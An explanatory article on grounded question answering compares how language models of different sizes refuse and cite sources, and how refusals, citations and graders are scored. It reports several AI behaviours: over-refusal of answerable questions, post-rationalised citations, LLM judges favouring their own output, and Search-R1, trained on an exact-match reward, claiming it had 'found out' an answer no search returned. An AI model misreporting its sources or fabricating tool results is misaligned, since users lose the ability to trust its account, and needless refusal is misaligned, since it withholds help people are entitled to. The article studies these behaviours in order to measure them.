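# How language models of different sizes refuse and cite sources in grounded question answering

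## What is grounded question answering, and when should a model refuse?

Grounded question answering means answering a question from supplied source passages, not from memory alone. A search step finds the passages, and a language model writes an answer from them, with citations showing which passage supports each sentence. If the passages don't contain the answer, the model should say so and refuse to answer. Web answer engines work this way, as do many company help desks and research tools for lawyers and doctors. A large model costs far more to run than a small one, so people who build these systems want to know whether it cites more accurately and is better at judging when to refuse.

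A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units, that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which set how strongly one unit influences the next. Current models have from under a billion to more than a trillion parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the network processes an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The model learns many facts in this process, which researchers call its parametric knowledge. Post-training then refines the model. One form of it, instruction tuning, uses examples of instructions paired with good replies to teach the model to follow instructions such as "answer only from the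 text below". Reasoning models get further training to write out intermediate steps before the final answer.

A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so it has no access to last week's news or to a company's private files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies this information by searching for relevant text and adding it to the model's input along with the question. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a boundary between models and systems, and places retrieval outside the model because retrieval has no trained parameters of its own. This boundary helps in tracing errors, since the search may have found the wrong text or the model may have misread the right text.

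### One question, four endings

A user might ask "When did the Forth Bridge open?", a question about a Scottish railway bridge that opened in 1890. The search step compares the question with a store of short text passages and returns the best matches, commonly five. Software numbers these passages and adds them to the model's input, with instructions to answer from them, put a marker such as [2] after each statement, and decline if the answer is missing. The model's reply can then turn out in four ways.

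- Passage 2 gives the opening date, and the model writes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890 [2]". This is a correct, cited answer.
- Passage 4 describes the Forth Road Bridge next door, and the model writes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1964 [4]". The date belongs to the other bridge, and the marker makes the mistake look checked. This is a confident wrong answer. If no passage held the right date, it is also a missed refusal.
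- No passage gives the date, and the model replies that it cannot find one. This is a right refusal.
- Passage 2 gives the date, and the model still replies that it cannot find one. This is a false refusal, also called over-refusal.

Deciding whether the passages "hold the answer" can take some judgement. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if someone could give a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. In their example, the question is which country Ali lives in. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes it so. The definition does not require the passage to be true. A passage that gives the wrong date for the Forth Bridge is still sufficient, and a model that repeats the date gives an answer that is grounded but wrong, a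 possibility that *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also points out.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) lists six defects that should lead a model to refuse: ambiguity, contradiction (one passage gives revenue as $10 million, another as $12 million), missing information, a false premise in the question, the wrong level of detail, and a request for opinion when the text has only facts.

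### Two rules for a right refusal

Suppose the five passages cover only the bridge's paint, cost and cantilevers, and the model declines to give a date. Suppose also that the same model answers "1890" every time when it is given no passages. Was the model right to refuse?

Under what we can call the source-bound rule, a model must refuse whenever the passages lack the answer. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, state this most plainly: if the documents are insufficient, the ideal response is a refusal, and an answer from memory is an error even when it is true. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, apply the same standard to questions from the logs of working business systems.

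Under the knowledge-bound rule, a model should refuse only when its answer would be wrong, so it should not refuse here, where its answer would have been right. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, count such a refusal as over-refusal. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, include the rule in their prompt, which says that the context may not help and that the model may decline if it does not know the answer either.

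Let P be the set of questions that a model can answer from its parameters, and R the set whose answers the retrieved passages contain. The source-bound rule requires the model to refuse every question outside R, while the knowledge-bound rule requires it to refuse only questions outside P ∪ R. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, into four groups by whether they belonged to P and whether they belonged to R. It did this for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

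| Model knows the answer | Passages hold the answer | Source-bound rule | Knowledge-bound rule | Questions, 7B model | Questions, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer | 2,225 | 3,669 |
| No | Yes | Answer | Answer | 4,391 | 2,809 |
| Yes | No | Refuse | Answer | 1,109 | 1,978 |
| No | No | Refuse | Refuse | 3,588 | 2,652 |

The two rules disagree only about questions that the model can answer but the passages do not cover, and larger models have more of these. By the source-bound rule, both models should refuse about 42% of the questions. By the knowledge-bound rule, the smaller should refuse 32% and the larger 24%. If both models refused the same questions, they would score almost the same under the source-bound rule, but the larger one would be judged to refuse too often under the knowledge-bound rule.

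Studies of refusal that seem to contradict each other often just differ in whether they let a model answer from its own knowledge or require it to rely on the supplied text. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3, at 70 billion parameters, declined 43.3% of the questions it could answer without the accompanying text when that text was unhelpful, and they scored every one of those refusals as an error. A grader that required answers to come from the text would have marked the refusals correct and the answers wrong, though a stricter instruction would probably have produced more refusals. Joren and colleagues report that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Those answers count as successes if the model may use its own knowledge, and as missed refusals if it may not.

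There are decent arguments for both rules. Readers can check a source-bound answer, and the documents may be newer than the model's training. Song and colleagues add that if true answers from memory earn credit, a model can score well while ignoring its documents, although they grant in a footnote that many applications expect the model to use what it knows. Sun and colleagues object that judging by the passages alone discards answers the model has, 1,978 of them for the 13B model. They also trained a 7B model on each rule, and the passages-only version got 58.9% overall accuracy against 64.1% for the combined one. I would not give that gap much weight in choosing a rule, because they graded both versions by the knowledge-bound key, so the passages-only model lost marks for doing what it had learned.

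The knowledge-bound rule also needs a separate answer key for every model, because someone has to establish which questions each model can answer without passages. Kim and colleagues ask each question ten times without passages, label it known if at least seven answers are right and unknown if none is, and drop the rest. A deployed system cannot run this test on a question whose answer nobody has yet. The dispute mostly disappears for a company's private documents, because the model can't answer questions about them from its training.

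### One sentence, cited three ways

A reader takes a marker such as [2] to mean that passage 2 supports the sentence, and also that the sentence came from passage 2. These can come apart. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, show how with a toy example. The question asks for the capital of Germany. Passage 1 states that it is Berlin, and passage 2 praises Berlin's night life. The model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and adds a marker:

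- It took the answer from passage 1 and cites passage 1. The citation is correct and faithful.
- It knew the answer already and cites passage 1 because the passage agrees. The citation is correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation.
- It knew the answer already and cites passage 2, where the word "Berlin" happens to appear. The citation is neither correct nor faithful.

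Citation correctness means that the cited passage supports the sentence, and citation faithfulness means that the model used that passage to produce it. Answer faithfulness is a looser test. It measures the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports, regardless of which passages the answer cites. Passage 1 supports the only claim here, so all three replies score 100%, including the one that cites the night life passage. The two replies that cite passage 1 are identical, and only an experiment on the model can tell them apart. Some papers use "answer faithfulness" for what Wallat and colleagues call citation correctness, so a "faithfulness" score is hard to interpret without its definition.

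### What "size" means, and what it hides

A model with fewer parameters needs less memory and less arithmetic per token, so it costs less to run. At the common precision of 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes of memory, too much for most phones. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs about 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Privacy is another reason to use a smaller model. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to an outside company, but it needs hardware that can hold the model. It also needs open weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as weights that a developer releases publicly for others to reuse and adapt.

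A single parameter count can mislead, though, because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides much of the network into sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives 1.6 trillion total parameters for the Pro model, with 49 billion active at a time, and 284 billion for Flash, with 13 billion active. Flash therefore uses about as many parameters per token as the 13B Llama 2, although it has more than twenty times as many in total. The active count determines how much compute each token takes, while the total determines how much memory the model needs and seems to matter for storing facts. Flash trails Pro on tests of knowledge, which DeepSeek attributes to its smaller scale, but gets comparable results on reasoning when allowed more thinking tokens.

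*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the successor model, which has 552 billion parameters in its main network, with 8 billion active while it reads its input and 16 billion while it writes. In grounded question answering, the passages are usually much longer than the answer, so the model processes most tokens with 8 billion parameters active.

Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. This changes the model but not its parameter count, so a result for a quantised copy may not hold for the original. Wallat and colleagues ran a 104-billion-parameter model at 4 bits to fit it on one graphics processor; at 16 bits, the weights alone would have taken about 208 gigabytes. Other models are released in low precision. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026), an engineering study, lists 4-bit weights for that model's experts and mostly 8-bit weights elsewhere.

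For many commercial models, nobody outside the company knows the parameter count, so researchers use product tiers such as "mini" or "flash" instead. The size of a tier can change between versions, as when DeepSeek's Flash tier nearly doubled in total parameters between V4 and V4.1. Different names can also suggest different sizes when the model is the same. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tested "DeepSeek Chat" and "DeepSeek Reasoner", both of which were V4-Flash, with its thinking mode off or on. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the same study could report only publicly documented properties.

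Differences in age are the biggest problem when comparing models of different sizes. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash matches the older V4-Pro on knowledge, reasoning and coding with about a third of the total parameters and a quarter of the active ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A small 2026 model beating a large 2024 one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. Comparisons are cleaner when the models come from one family, were released together and were trained in the same way.

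### Terms

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Grounded question answering | Answering from supplied passages and not from memory alone |
| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | A set-up in which a search step finds passages and a model writes from them |
| Parametric knowledge | What a model can recall from training without a source |
| Model size | Number of parameters, or product tier where the number is secret |
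| Sufficient context | Retrieved text with enough information to answer the question |
| Refusal (abstention) | Declining for lack of adequate evidence, not on safety grounds |
| Missed refusal | An answer where the model should have refused |
| False refusal (over-refusal) | A refusal where the model should have answered |
| Answer faithfulness | Share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports |
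| Citation correctness | Whether the cited passage supports its sentence |
| Citation faithfulness | Whether the model used the cited passage to produce the sentence |
| Post-rationalisation | Citing a passage that the model did not use for the claim |
| Calibration | Match between a model's confidence and how often it is right |
| LLM judge | A language model that grades another model's output |
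| Reasoning model | A model trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer |

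## How are refusals and citations scored?

To score a test of grounded question answering, a grader needs to know whether the retrieved passages contain the answer to each question, and what that answer is. Under the source-bound rule, a model should answer if the passages contain the answer and refuse if they don't, so each reply falls into one of five groups. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and the passages contain the answers to 70 of them.

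| Do the passages hold the answer? | Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right answer | 63 | 46 |
| Yes | Wrong answer | 5 | 4 |
| Yes | False refusal | 2 | 20 |
| No | Right refusal | 12 | 27 |
| No | Missed refusal | 18 | 3 |

Model A responds correctly to 75 questions and Model B to 73, so A scores slightly higher on plain accuracy. But A gives 23 wrong answers and B only 7 under the source-bound rule, which counts every missed refusal as a wrong answer. Most of B's failures are false refusals, which waste the user's time but don't mislead them.

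### Rates for refusals and guesses

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed refusal rate | Missed refusals ÷ unanswerable questions | 18/30 = 60% | 3/30 = 10% |
| False refusal rate | False refusals ÷ answerable questions | 2/70 = 2.9% | 20/70 = 28.6% |
| Refusal precision | Right refusals ÷ all refusals | 12/14 = 85.7% | 27/47 = 57.4% |
| Refusal recall | Right refusals ÷ unanswerable questions | 12/30 = 40% | 27/30 = 90% |
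| Guess rate | Wrong answers ÷ questions without a right answer | 23/37 = 62.2% | 7/54 = 13.0% |

Refusal recall is 100% minus the missed refusal rate, so it adds no new information. Refusal precision does, but it depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. If 70 of the 100 questions were unanswerable instead of 30, and Model B's refusal rates on answerable and unanswerable questions stayed the same, its refusal precision would rise from 57% to 88%. This makes refusal precision hard to compare across test sets.

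The guess rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly, which also includes refusals and partly right answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this rate in a test of memory in which models get no passages.

A model that refuses every question has a guess rate and a missed refusal rate of zero, so both need a false refusal rate beside them. Muhamed and colleagues found a case close to this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have given on their single-document test, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. (Their main refusal score is stricter than the rates above, because a refusal must also give the right reason.)

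Many papers report a "hallucination rate", but they don't all define it the same way. Under the four definitions below, the same 100 replies from Model A give rates from 23% to 92%. Jackson and colleagues use the term for the guess rate, which is 62% for Model A and 13% for Model B. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 23% and 7%. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the term for missed refusals, which gives 60% and 10%. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory in healthcare assistants, divides wrong answers by all incorrect responses, which gives 92% and 26% if right refusals don't count as incorrect.

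### What a wrong answer costs

Plain accuracy treats a wrong answer and a false refusal as equally bad. A scoring rule can change this by subtracting points for wrong answers. Suppose a model gains one point for each right answer or right refusal and loses one point for each wrong answer. Model A then gets 75 − 23 = 52 and Model B gets 73 − 7 = 66, which reverses their ranking under plain accuracy. Any penalty above an eighth of a point would do the same.

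Scores also depend on whether correct refusals earn credit. Jackson and colleagues subtract one point for a wrong answer and give zero for every refusal, correct or not. *CRAG* (2024), an earlier benchmark for retrieval systems, does the same but also gives half a point for an answer with minor errors. Under Jackson and colleagues' rule, Model A scores 63 − 23 = 40 and Model B scores 46 − 7 = 39, so A is again ahead by one point.

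*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of commercial RAG products, takes off four points for a wrong answer. Under this rule, Model A would score −29 and Model B +18. The choice of four comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model's answer has probability p of being right, a wrong answer loses k points, and a refusal scores zero. Answering then scores p − k(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(k + 1). With no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a refusal. With a one-point penalty, p must be above 50%, and with a four-point penalty, above 80%.

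The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm it does, which will differ between a film quiz and a drug dose. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused all their questions would score zero and still come fourth among the 36 models they tested. The most cautious model they tested answered 42% of the questions.

What the models are told about the scoring also matters. Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if confident and tell them that refusing is better than being wrong. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* gives no such warning and applies the penalty for wrong answers afterwards, so its scores reflect how each product behaves as sold.

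### Scoring citations

Citations are scored separately. The standard definitions come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ALCE benchmark. In ALCE, models answer 3,000 questions using 100-word passages. An entailment model called TRUE, which has 11 billion parameters, then checks the citations in place of human graders. It takes two texts and outputs 1 if the first supports the second and 0 if it does not.

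An answer's citation recall is the average score of its sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, support all of it. Otherwise, it scores 0.

Citation precision applies to each citation and is meant to catch irrelevant ones. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the sentence on its own and the other cited passages do. Irrelevant citations score 0, as does every citation on a sentence whose recall is 0. All other citations score 1.

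Suppose a model writes "The Forth Bridge is a steel bridge that opened in 1890 [2][4][5]". Passage 2 gives the date, passage 5 mentions the steel, and passage 4 is about the nearby road bridge. Together the passages support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Passages 2 and 5 each supply a fact the others lack, so both citations score 1. Passage 4 supports nothing in the sentence, and the other two passages are enough without it, so its citation scores 0. The sentence's citation precision is therefore 2/3.

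The method can wrongly penalize a citation that supports only part of a sentence. If passage 2 gave both the date and the steel, it would support the whole sentence on its own, and the citation to passage 5 would score 0 even though passage 5 confirms the steel. *ALiiCE* (2024), which proposes scoring citations claim by claim, shows this with a real answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say it makes ALCE's precision scores lower than those human graders would give.

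TRUE gave the same verdict as human graders 85.1% of the time for citation recall and 77.6% for citation precision, and the two methods ranked the tested systems in the same order. The automatic score matched human grading less closely when a system used that score to choose its answers. When ChatGPT wrote four answers and software kept the one with the best automatic citation recall, that score rose by 8.6 points on one dataset, while recall as judged by humans rose by only 4.6.

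Both metrics measure citation correctness, so a post-rationalised citation can get a perfect score. A system can also get almost perfect citation scores by copying out the first retrieved passage and citing it, whether or not the passage answers the question. This shows up in ALCE only because fluency and answer correctness are scored separately.

### Trust-Score: refusals and citations in one number

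ALCE's formula gives refusals a citation recall of zero because they have nothing to cite. In 2024, Song and colleagues introduced Trust-Score, the average of three F1 scores, to grade refusals and citations together. An F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low.

- The refusal part averages two F1 scores, one for refusing unanswerable questions and one for answering answerable ones. Model A gets 54.5 and 87.2, an average of 70.9. Model B gets 70.1 and 81.3, an average of 75.7.
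- The correctness part looks at the claims in the answer key that the passages contain, and takes the share of them that the model states. It divides the total by the number of questions answered for precision, and by the number of answerable questions for recall. If each question has one such claim, Model A gets 80.8 and Model B 74.8.
- The citation part is the F1 score of ALCE's citation precision and recall, over answered questions only.

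If both models scored 80 for citations, their Trust-Scores would be nearly equal, at 77.2 and 76.8, because Trust-Score has no extra penalty for a confident wrong answer. The one-point penalty put the same two models 14 points apart.

Because the citation part of Trust-Score leaves out refusals, a model can score well on it while answering very few questions. Song and colleagues tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on 948 questions, and it answered 1.48% of them, or about 14. Its citations on those answers earned a citation score of 86.5. Its other two scores were 3.0 and 28.6, which made its Trust-Score 39.4. A 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that answered 60% of the questions got a Trust-Score of 32.3. Someone who saw only the Trust-Scores could easily conclude that the larger model was better at grounded question answering, even though it answered almost nothing. Reports should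 therefore give the share of questions answered alongside the Trust-Score.

### How precision alone rewards saying little

The same problem affects answer faithfulness, a kind of precision that checks only the claims an answer makes. An answer that makes a single supported claim scores 100%, however much it leaves out. Measuring what is missing requires a list of everything the answer should contain, and most questions have no such list.

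*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) uses Formula 1 motor racing, where such a list is possible. Public timing data record each car's laps, tyres and pit stops. Santillana wrote fixed rules that extract the strategic events from these data, without a language model or a human annotator. One rule finds pit stops from the changes between a driver's stints. Others find attempts to gain a place by stopping before or after a rival, and keep only pairs of drivers who were close together on track.

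Each decision has a full list of its checkable facts, which Santillana calls a complete oracle. For one driver's tyre strategy, these facts are the number of stops, the lap of each stop, the tyre changes and the finishing position. The benchmark has 7,253 decisions from 157 races.

Models received the data for a decision and had to explain it in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Another language model split each explanation into claims, and a program checked them against the list. Precision is the share of a model's claims that the data support, and recall is the share of the listed facts that the model stated correctly. The main comparison used a sample of 207 decisions. These are the Portuguese results, in order of precision:

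| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Claims per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Grok 4.3 ranks first by precision and last by F1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks last by precision and first by F1. Grok's drop reflects small differences in score, since five of the six models are within 0.04 of each other on both measures. Claude's rise is much clearer, because it made more than twice as many claims as most of the others and covered 84% of the facts, while no other model covered more than about half.

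The change was smaller in English, where Claude had the highest precision, Grok had the highest F1, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from last place to third. Santillana repeated the test with weather forecasts, where the full list of facts is temperature, wind, chance of rain and sky conditions. The most precise model was again not the most complete, but the effect was smaller, probably because a forecast has few facts to leave out.

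Santillana tested, in English, whether the models said little because the prompt hadn't asked for more. With a prompt that told five models to state every fact the data supported, average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Santillana concludes that the prompt did not cause the gaps. But Grok's recall fell from 0.84 to 0.27, which is odd enough to make a scoring fault worth ruling out. Santillana reports that failed extractions had silently counted as zero in earlier runs, and had reversed a ranking until a repeat run fixed it.

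The oracle is also complete only for the types of fact that the rules cover. One model named a driver who was not in its data and added a story about the championship. It still got a perfect precision score, because the checker had no category for such claims.

Ordinary grounded question answering has no such oracle, though an answer key can partly replace one. For example, the correctness part of Trust-Score measures how many of the claims in its answer key a response covers. A faithfulness score that doesn't measure coverage will favour the model that writes least, which can distort a comparison of sizes if the smaller models write shorter answers.

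### How graders err

All these scores depend on the verdicts of a grader, either an entailment model or an LLM judge. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic graders on the same cited answers about scientific papers. The most lenient grader marked about 3% of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked up to 18%. Three of the graders mostly agreed on which citations were supported but not on which were unsupported. When one of the three flagged a citation, another accepted it 60–80% of the time.

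Goo and colleagues also tested the graders on 208 pairs of claims and passages with human labels. The lenient grader accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest accepted only 25% of the supported claims but caught 97% of the unsupported ones. If most citations in the cited answers were good, these error rates can't have carried over unchanged, because a grader that rejected three-quarters of good citations would have flagged far more than 18% of the total. So a grader's error rates on one set of texts may not hold on another.

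Some graders compare strings of text. If the answer key is "1890", a strict exact match fails the reply "It opened in March 1890". ALCE avoids this on one of its datasets by searching for the key anywhere in the reply, but then "either 1889 or 1890" passes too. Text search can also mislabel questions as answerable. In an example from Song and colleagues, the question is how many state parks Virginia has, and the right answer is 38. The search wrongly marked it as answerable because a retrieved passage mentioned 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail. They use TRUE to reject such false matches. They run TRUE only when the search finds a match, so a passage that says "thirty-eight" would count as lacking the answer.

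Detecting refusals has similar problems. *MedMemoryBench* looks for phrases saying, for example, that the information was not found. A model that writes this and then gives a date from memory could be scored as having refused.

LLM judges can also misclassify refusals as unfaithful answers. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Ren first tried gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the judge of faithfulness, but rejected it because it labelled refusals and omissions as hallucinations. In the replacement, a 70-billion-parameter detector flags suspicious answers, and GPT-5 then sorts them by cause. Only contradictions of the passages and unsupported additions count as unfaithful.

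This correction greatly changes a comparison of model sizes. Ren tested Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on 2,989 questions, supplied with passages that contained relevant guidance. With the original prompt, contradictions, additions, omissions and refusals together made up 5.7% of the small model's answers and 2.8% of the large one's. Without the omissions and refusals, the figures were 2.6% and 2.5%, so the small model had looked twice as unfaithful mainly because it was more cautious.

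Long answers are hard to score for faithfulness. The detector misses some unfaithful answers, so Ren had GPT-5 recheck 50 of the passed answers from each set-up and scaled up the result. With the most detailed prompt, this raised the large model's estimated share of unfaithful answers from 0.97% to 96.0%. Ren argues that the 96.0% reflects answer length, because GPT-5 marked down sound medical detail that the three supplied passages did not contain. That may be too generous to the model, since Ren's own definition counts any claim that goes beyond the passages as an unsupported addition, even if it is true. The real share could be well above 1%, but neither estimate is reliable enough to establish it.

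Agreement with human graders can be a misleading test of a judge. In a separate exercise, Ren compared judges with physicians who had marked whether medical answers met certain criteria. A fake judge that marked every criterion as met agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for gpt-oss-120b. But on the criteria that physicians had marked as not met, gpt-oss-120b agreed 67.9% of the time and the fake judge never did. GPT-5, a stronger model, caught more of these unmet criteria, but it also rejected about 30% of the criteria that physicians had marked as met.

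Another known bias is self-preference, in which a model rates its own output more favorably than other models' output. Muhamed and colleagues had four models write test questions and check both their own and each other's. On average, the models approved 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of the others', but Claude Sonnet 4 approved 75.7% of its own and 97.3% of the others'. To guard against such biases, Muhamed and colleagues kept only the questions that all four models approved. They had no similar safeguard when grading answers on their single-document test, where Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge and also one of the models tested.

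Santillana used an OpenAI model to extract claims from all the explanations, including those by GPT-5.5, so the extraction could have favored OpenAI's own model. To check for this, Santillana repeated the extraction with DeepSeek-V3.2 and got the same ranking of models. DeepSeek-V3.2 was also one of the models being ranked, but if self-preference had determined the order, the two extractors would probably have produced different rankings.

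## What do models do when the retrieved text lacks the answer?

A search for the Forth Bridge's opening date can fail by returning an empty list, off-topic passages (for example, about canals in Venice), or on-topic passages that omit the date, such as a history of the bridge's design or a page on the road bridge next door. The source-bound rule requires a refusal in all three cases. On-topic passages cause the most trouble because they contain dates and names that look like answers. Most tests of refusal use on-topic passages, and much less is known about how models respond to an empty list.

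### An empty result list

Few tests cover an empty list of search results, partly because search tools rarely return one. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated memory assistant, explains that a ranking function always returns its best candidates, even when the user asks about a conversation that the assistant never recorded.

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, directly tested the effect of returning an empty list. They took 557 questions that Wikipedia can answer and deleted the articles with the answers, and any other passage containing the answer's wording. Each model could search the remaining passages up to eight times. In one version, the search tool worked normally and returned the best remaining matches, usually five. In another, it returned an empty list every time. The prompt allowed "unknown" as an answer but didn't warn that a search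 could fail.

The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer to the 257 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries.

| Model | Wrong answers, ordinary passages | Wrong answers, empty list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 94.2% | 92.2% |

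The two Qwen models nearly stopped giving wrong answers when the list was empty. Haiku, Anthropic's small model, was less consistent. Its refusal rate rose from 15.6% to 25.3% on these questions, but from 40.7% to 71.7% on the other 300, which need facts from more than one article.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever refused in either version, because it answered from memory. With ordinary passages, none of which held the answer, it answered 35.0% of the Natural Questions correctly and another 35.0% wrongly. Most of the remaining runs ended without a final answer. The source-bound rule counts both the correct and the wrong answers as missed refusals, while the knowledge-bound rule accepts the correct ones. Chandradevan and colleagues did not try the empty list on the larger Claude Opus 5.5. When the tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results, Opus refused only 2.7% of the Natural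 Questions.

Search-R1 never refused to answer when the list of search results was empty. Its developers trained it to search by rewarding exact matches with the right answer, and "unknown" never earned a reward. It also made up search results. After four searches in a row returned only a notice that there were no reliable results, it wrote that it had "found out" that Polonius was the father of Laertes, which is true in *Hamlet* but did not come from any search.

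In a third version, the tool returned its ordinary passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant. Averaged over the two Qwen models and Haiku, the warning raised the refusal rate only from 24.4% to 29.2%, while the empty list raised it to 79.4%. Chandradevan and colleagues graded answers by string matching, which marks some right answers as wrong, so they treat their wrong-answer rates as upper bounds. The gaps between the versions are too large for these grading errors to explain.

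Other experiments test a similar case in which the model gets no text at all, and so no sign that a search has failed. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) asked five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions about news that appeared after their training. Without a search tool, the models chose "not enough information" for 43–77% of the questions. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a study of what models carry over from earlier work, two models refused all 96 arithmetic problems when their memory was empty, but gave confident wrong answers when it held an old wrong value.

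Models sometimes answer even when they are given no retrieved text. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes a test in which two models answered questions about a fictional world, Aventuria, without retrieval. Both invented answers and scored close to the minimum. The larger model used people and places from elsewhere in Aventuria, which made its answers more plausible but no more correct.

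### Off-topic passages

The highest refusal score with off-topic passages comes from a memory system, software that searches a user's past conversations. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) used a language model to write conversation histories for 50 imaginary users, along with questions about facts that each history did or did not contain. For each question, the system retrieved five chunks of the user's history, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B answered from them. When the history did not contain the fact, the model answered correctly 99.0% of the time.

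Deng's test made it easy to refuse correctly, because the prompt supplied the right answer almost word for word. It instructed the model to say "no, we have not discussed that" if the chunks were not relevant. A typical question was whether the person had ever mentioned a peanut allergy, and the answer key was "no / never mentioned". The prompt's wording suits questions about whether something came up, because "no" is a complete answer to them, but it does not answer a question such as "When did the Forth Bridge open?"

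A model that answered every question with the clause would have scored 100% on the questions about absent facts. When the history contained the fact, Qwen3-4B answered correctly only 35.3% of the time. Some of those failures may be false refusals, and in others the search may have missed the right chunk.

The off-topic chunks seem to have helped. In another version, Deng replaced retrieval with a small set of extra weights trained on each user's history but kept the refusal clause. That model handled absent facts correctly 53.3% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the clause refers to retrieved chunks, and this version had none.

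Memory systems do much worse on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations that includes questions the conversations do not answer. *REMem* (2026) reports that its memory system, also called REMem, had a refusal precision of 73.3% and a refusal recall of 56.8%. A rival system, Graphiti, had a higher recall of 83.6% but a precision of 38.9%. About 580 of its 954 refusals were false.

### On-topic passages that omit the answer

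In *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced RGB, a benchmark of 300 English and 300 Chinese questions. They based the questions on recent news so that models would not already know the answers. In its negative rejection test, each model received five passages that were relevant to the question but did not contain the answer. The prompt included a set sentence for the model to use when refusing.

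ChatGPT did best of the six models, refusing 45.0% of the English questions and 43.3% of the Chinese ones. The other five, with 6 or 7 billion parameters, refused 25–41% of the English questions. ChatGPT also judged which replies counted as refusals, including its own. If only the exact prescribed refusal sentence counts, ChatGPT's English rate falls to 24.7%, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has the highest rate, 31.0%.

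Retrieved text that is on topic but lacks the answer can mislead a model. When asked which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, ChatGLM2-6B answered Germany, using medal counts from the 2018 games. The right answer was Norway. The model was also asked who would direct the film *Irredeemable*. It named Adam McKay, a writer-director whom a passage linked to the film without stating that he would direct it.

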